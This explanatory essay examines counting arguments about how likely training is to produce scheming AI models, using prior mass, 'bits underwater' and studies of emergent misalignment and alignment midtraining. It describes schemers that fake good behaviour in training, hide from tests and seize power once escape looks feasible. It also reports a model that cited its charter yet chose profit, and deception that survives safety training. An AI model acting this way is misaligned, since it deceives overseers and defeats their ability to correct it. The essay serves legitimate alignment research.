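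Later work gives the general solution mixed support. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules to find a different solution, but no strong run was better aligned in general while fitting the narrow data equally well. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect depends heavily on the training data. Rewriting the examples in a different format, such as turning advice into computer code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. Models also behaved worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data.

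Li and colleagues then looked for a common direction of change inside the misaligned models. Models trained on medical and financial advice had changed in similar ways, but a model trained on insecure code had changed in a nearly unrelated way. If "be evil" were a single concept with one short pointer, we would expect these models to have changed in more similar ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that some apparent reversals of misalignment came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. So the number of bits needed to specify a broad trait can change with details of the data that seem to have little to do with goals, even when the pretrained model is the same.

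### From behavior to goals

A short adapter that makes a model do well on a task doesn't put an upper limit on the bits needed for an acceptable goal. Aligned models and schemers can both do well, so the acceptable models are only some of those that pass. Their cost is

cost of passing the training tests + log₂(1 / share of the passing prior mass that is acceptable).

If passing takes 200 bits and one part in 1,024 of the passing mass is acceptable, the acceptable models take 10 more bits, or 210 in total. Experiments with small adapters provide evidence about the 200 bits, which aligned models and schemers share. The argument about scheming concerns the other 10.

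Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, created a situation where that second term can be studied. Their models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run, either to maximize profit or to follow a charter of rules. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then taught all the models the task with 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

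In new cases where the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had earlier been trained on text about the charter, and chose profit 92 percent of the time if that text was about profit. The examples of the task were the same for both versions, so the earlier training determined which motive each one acted on.

This influence was easy to override. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases that favored profit over the charter, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13 percent of the time. Writing down which of five ships to choose takes about 2.3 bits, so the 164 choices contain only about 380 bits. The documents about the charter totaled 190 million tokens, or pieces of words. A small amount of information can therefore change what a pretrained model pursues, including in the wrong direction.

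In conversation, the changed model was hard to tell from the unchanged one. It showed about as much knowledge of the charter and was about as likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

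## Does measuring whole sets make scheming look more or less likely?

Measuring whole sets could make scheming look more or less likely. It raises the probability of acceptable goals, but also that of scheming goals, so the result depends on which increases more. It also depends on training, which removes goals that perform badly, however probable they were at first.

Let A be the acceptable set, S the set of goals that lead to scheming, and T the set of goals that perform well in training. The quantity of interest is

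P(A and T) / P(S and T).

If the goals in T all fit the data equally well and training behaves like sampling from the prior, this ratio is the odds of getting an acceptable model rather than a schemer. (A schemer's own goal might happen to be a good one, which would put it in both sets. For simplicity, we count such a model only as a schemer.)

Requiring good performance narrows the set of non-scheming goals more than the set of scheming ones. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger points out that a schemer performs equally well whether it cares about gold coins, stamps or paperclips, because it plays along in every case. A model that isn't scheming does well only if its goal is close to what training rewards.

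Suppose scheming goals have about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the prior mass, and a quarter of that mass performs well. All other goals together have nearly all the prior mass, but only 2⁻³⁰ of it performs well. Among goals that perform well, scheming goals then have a mass of 2⁻²² and the others have about 2⁻³⁰, so scheming is about 256 times more probable despite starting out about a million times less probable. The acceptable goals are only some of the others, so scheming's advantage over them is at least as large.

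These shares are invented, and the argument applies only to models capable of scheming. If a model can't work out why performing well in training would help it, a random long-term goal will make it perform badly, like any other wrong goal.

### Bits underwater

Hubinger says in the same talk that he often thinks of alignment as being "some number of bits underwater". He means the relative sizes of the two classes, so the number is the logarithm of the ratio turned upside down:

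bits underwater = log₂ (P(S and T) / P(A and T)).

At 10 bits underwater, schemers are 1,024 times as probable as acceptable models. Hubinger thinks that would be a fairly good position, because developers might make up the ten bits with an ordinary technique such as combining several models. At 10,000 bits, schemers are about 10³⁰¹⁰ times as probable, and developers might have to fundamentally change how training works. He says it is unclear where we are, but guesses that we are underwater.

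A step gains some bits whenever acceptable models are more likely than schemers to survive it. A test that catches 99 percent of schemers and passes every acceptable model gains log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Two such tests would more than make up for a ten-bit deficit, while a deficit of 10,000 bits would take about 1,500. These totals assume the tests are independent, which is unlikely, since a schemer that recognizes one test will probably recognize similar ones.

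Closing the gap to zero bits isn't enough, because it only makes schemers and acceptable models equally probable. Lowering the odds of a schemer to about one in a thousand takes another ten bits in favor of acceptable models.

Hubinger would rather get the bits from tools that inspect a model's internals early on, before there is a schemer with a reason to hide from them. He doesn't expect more examples of good behavior to supply the bits, because he assumes schemers already behave perfectly in training. He warns that if developers catch a schemer and train it to stop, it may just get better at hiding.

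Belrose and Pope are far more optimistic. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* puts the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, which makes schemers at least ten bits less probable than all other models combined.

### Widening both sets

As with Hubinger's free bits, we have to count whole sets on both sides:

bits underwater for whole sets = bits underwater for the simplest goals + bits that schemers gain − bits that acceptable goals gain.

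For example, suppose acceptable goals are 10 bits behind schemers when we compare only the simplest goal of each kind. If counting whole sets gains 30 bits for acceptable goals and 40 for schemers, acceptable goals end up 20 bits behind. Counting many acceptable goals doesn't help if schemers gain just as much from counting theirs. Under a universal prior, neither side can gain much unless its set is very peculiar, so the choice of measure makes little difference when the gap is large. Under a parameter prior, both gains could be large, and nobody has measured either.

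Many goals that perform well belong to neither set. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of models that want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. One might want high reward on the whole training episode, another might want training to reinforce each of its actions, and a third might want developers to deploy it. These models aren't schemers, because they have no further goal that reward or deployment would serve. They also aren't what developers intended, and some might try to disempower people once they were capable enough.

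Whether such goals are acceptable depends on the tolerance. The table divides the mass of all well-performing goals into 1,024 parts.

| Tolerance | Acceptable | Scheming | Neither | Bits underwater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 64 | 959 | 6 |
| Looser | 32 | 64 | 928 | 1 |
| Very loose | 512 | 64 | 448 | −3 |

Loosening the tolerance turns a deficit of six bits into a lead of three, but the chance of a schemer stays at about 6 percent in every row, because changing what people would accept doesn't change the models that training produces. Counting more goals as acceptable lowers the estimated chance of a schemer only if the earlier estimate left those goals out entirely.

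The chance of a schemer can also rise while the ratio of schemers to acceptable goals stays the same. Suppose developers find a test that removes 99 percent of the goals in the middle row's "neither" column and nothing else. Schemers then make up 61 percent of what remains and acceptable goals make up 30 percent, so schemers are still ahead by one bit. Redwood Research thinks something like this could happen, because models that seek reward are probably noticeable at first. Developers who train away the ones they notice risk ending up with schemers or other models that are harder to detect.

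### Reward and the long run

In the comments under Belrose and Pope's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised two considerations about the sizes of these sets. The first is that nobody knows the right measure, so the mass on directly pursuing reward, or something that tracks it almost perfectly, might be as large as the mass on all long-run goals combined. He is somewhat sympathetic to rejecting counting arguments for this reason.

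Redwood Research gives a reason to expect a lot of mass on reward-seeking models. A schemer needs extra computation to seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If training never uses the part that determines when to stop, that part might degrade or never develop, leaving a model that simply seeks reward.

Greenblatt's second consideration makes scheming look more likely. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the signals inside a network. A network trained by reinforcement learning may predict many long-run outcomes, if only as intermediate steps, but it needs to compute a close match to reward only once. A probe with random weights is far more likely to depend mostly on long-run outcomes than to match reward almost perfectly.

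Suppose a network has 1,000 independent signals of equal strength, 600 of which concern the long run. A random probe will almost certainly get more than half of its variation from those 600. The chance that the probe has a correlation of 0.9 or more with one particular signal, such as predicted reward, is about 2⁻¹²⁰⁰. Even if only 100 signals concerned the long run, the chance of getting more than half of the variation from them would be about 2⁻²⁷⁰, still vastly larger than 2⁻¹²⁰⁰.

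But training strengthens whatever leads to reward rather than picking a goal by drawing a random probe, so a signal that tracks reward may have far more influence than the other 999. Greenblatt also assumes that the model has a distinct place for its goal, that its predictions take account of what that place contains, and that it has to reason explicitly about how to score well. He says people could reasonably dispute these assumptions, and he doesn't estimate how much mass either side has.

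*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also expresses uncertainty. Of the factors that could lead to deceptive alignment, it expresses the most uncertainty about whether training will produce undesirable long-term goals.

### Would the same counting predict overfitting?

Belrose and Pope object that counting arguments prove too much. Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, so more than 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ functions fit the training data. Almost all of these functions get nearly all the other sums wrong. If they were all equally probable, it would take about 614 million bits to describe the set of functions that get at least half of the remaining sums right. Networks usually learn patterns that carry over to new cases, so counting functions gives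 the wrong prediction.

They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favor some. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. In other cases, the probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, someone who divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" will give every event a 50 percent chance.

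Prior mass doesn't have this defect. If we split a goal with probability 1/8 into eight variants, we have eight goals instead of one, but their total probability is still 1/8. The objection applies again, though, if someone has no idea what the probabilities are and assigns them by counting goals.

Hubinger replies that the argument should count infinite strings of random bits, and that it then correctly predicts that networks generalize. Suppose a simple rule for addition takes 100 bits, while a memorizing program needs 200 bits of basic logic and another 1,000 that determine its answers to new sums. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such memorizing programs, so a plain count favors memorizing. But each has probability 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, so together they have probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is far less than the simple rule's 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The number of memorizing programs makes up for the 1,000 extra bits but not for the longer basic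 logic. Hubinger argues that the basic logic of scheming is short, since any long-term objective will do, so the prior that predicts good generalization also predicts scheming. He says he would worry much less about deception if networks did tend to memorize.

Belrose answers that the universal prior gives shorter programs exponentially more probability, so it isn't indifferent. She also sees no reason to expect an argument about such programs to apply to neural networks. If the universal prior does lead to scheming, she takes that as a reason not to use it to model real training.

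Hubinger agrees that applying such theory to real systems is "quite fraught". He would happily count over a network's actual weights, but thinks we don't understand them well enough. Belrose says the correct version would use the distribution of the initial weights, which doesn't rely on the principle of indifference, though she wouldn't call it a counting argument. They agree more than the exchange suggests. Both would accept the mass of each set under a parameter prior as a meaningful quantity, but neither has a value for it.

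Carlsmith defends a looser kind of counting in his reply to the post. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf last week, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. That tells us little about where he ate. Learning that he loves Mexican food would tell us much more. If he were 20 times as likely to choose any given Mexican restaurant as any given Chinese one, the chance that he ate Mexican food would rise from 9 percent to about 67 percent.

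The failure of the counting argument for overfitting doesn't show, by analogy, that training disfavors schemers. Showing that requires evidence about what training favors, and Belrose and Pope offer some. They argue that networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior drastically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. Carlsmith questions arguments of this type because a schemer pursues the same goal before and after it escapes.

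Hubinger cites experiments in which he and his colleagues trained deceptive reasoning into models. Later safety training removed it from small models but not from large ones. A critic in the thread replied that the researchers had planted the deception themselves, and that deception a model developed in pursuit of its own goal might respond differently to training. The experiments tested whether existing deception survives safety training, so they don't directly measure how much prior mass schemers have.

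### Is the measure circular?

Carlsmith's objection about "trivial simplicity" applies to sets too, because a set's description length is just another way of writing its prior mass. He uses a separate term, "selection simplicity", for the amount of work needed to narrow a whole space down to part of it.

Carlsmith's example is a box of gas, in which it takes less work to spread the molecules roughly evenly than to get them all into one corner. With 100 molecules that are each equally likely to be in either half of the box, specifying that between 40 and 60 are in the left half takes 0.05 bits, while specifying that all of them are there takes 100 bits. But specifying any one evenly spread arrangement molecule by molecule also takes 100 bits. Carlsmith suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple mean only that the set is easy to land in, which just restates the counting argument.

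A set measure can still rest on an independent notion of simplicity. Carlsmith often uses one such notion, the number of parameters a network uses to represent a goal. One could assume that training favors goals represented with fewer parameters, assign each goal a probability on that basis, and add up the probabilities in each set. The resulting prediction isn't circular, because the assumption about training could be false.

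Suppose there are 2²⁰ acceptable goals that use 60 parameters each and 2¹⁰ scheming goals that use 10 each. The acceptable goals have a ten-bit advantage because there are more of them, but each of their 50 extra parameters reduces that advantage.

| Bits that each extra parameter adds to a goal's cost | Which set is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | schemers, by 40 bits |
| 0.2 | neither |
| 0.01 | acceptable goals, by 9.5 bits |

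When the preference for simplicity is weak, the number of goals of each kind determines which kind is more likely. If there were instead 2²⁰ scheming goals and 2¹⁰ acceptable ones, schemers would be ahead in every row. Carlsmith points out that a few dozen parameters hardly matter in a model with a trillion, which suggests that the preference is weak.

It may also be a mistake to infer the strength of this preference for simplicity from how well networks generalize. Carlsmith notes that training might favor simple patterns because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. Unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no true goals for a model to discover, so this explanation gives less reason to expect simple goals than to expect simple beliefs.

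A parameter prior avoids circularity without mentioning simplicity, because developers choose the distribution of the initial weights before training starts.

### What if a model has no separate goal?

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a goal that can be described separately from its behavior. They call the view that an AI's goal explains its behavior "goal realism", and prefer the view that talk about goals is a way of classifying patterns of behavior. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a general planner with a replaceable goal, since such a planner would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another.

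Even an explicit objective can be a poor guide to behavior. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which one language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough proposals, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. They see no reason it would start plotting to prevent lawsuits.

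Carlsmith responds that explicit goals do explain some behavior, such as buying a plane ticket because you want to go to New York. He thinks AIs have goals in a fairly full sense if they plan as strategically as people do, and he finds scheming a far stranger hypothesis if they have goals only in a much weaker sense.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that evolution also trained whole organisms at once, and they still developed distinct parts. He expects networks to develop general-purpose search for the same reasons they generalize, because it compresses many solutions into one. But he says nobody can define such search precisely yet, and he doubts that current designs favor it.

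The measure doesn't depend on whether any network contains a goal. We can sort the functions a network might compute by how the model would behave in various situations. The acceptable set then contains the functions under which the model behaves well enough in all the situations that matter. The scheming set contains those under which it performs well in training and takes power when it is likely to succeed. Each set has a prior mass. Belrose and Pope themselves say that a goal can't change unless behavior changes in some possible situation. If so, every set of goals corresponds to a set of behaviors with the same mass.

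The shortcuts for estimating that mass are less reliable. Hubinger's calculation with free bits treats the objective as a separate piece of a program. If a program has no such piece, we can't infer how probable a behavior is from the length of an objective. In the hospital example, the same objective would lead to different behavior if a different language model proposed the plans.

The count of schemers changes too, depending on whether we count goals or behaviors. A model whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is hydrogen may act identically until one of them has power. If 2⁴⁰ scheming goals all lead to the same behavior up to that point, they count as 2⁴⁰ goals but one behavior. Treating all goals as equally probable then gives a very different probability of scheming from treating all behaviors as equally probable. A parameter prior gives the same probability either way, because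 the single behavior includes the weight settings for all 2⁴⁰ goals.

A behavioral measure also has to specify which situations it covers. Belrose and Pope say that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that a system could have harmless short-term goals in some contexts and undesirable long-term ones in others. The same model might then count as acceptable if the measure covers only the situations it meets in its first year of use, and as a schemer if the measure covers more situations.
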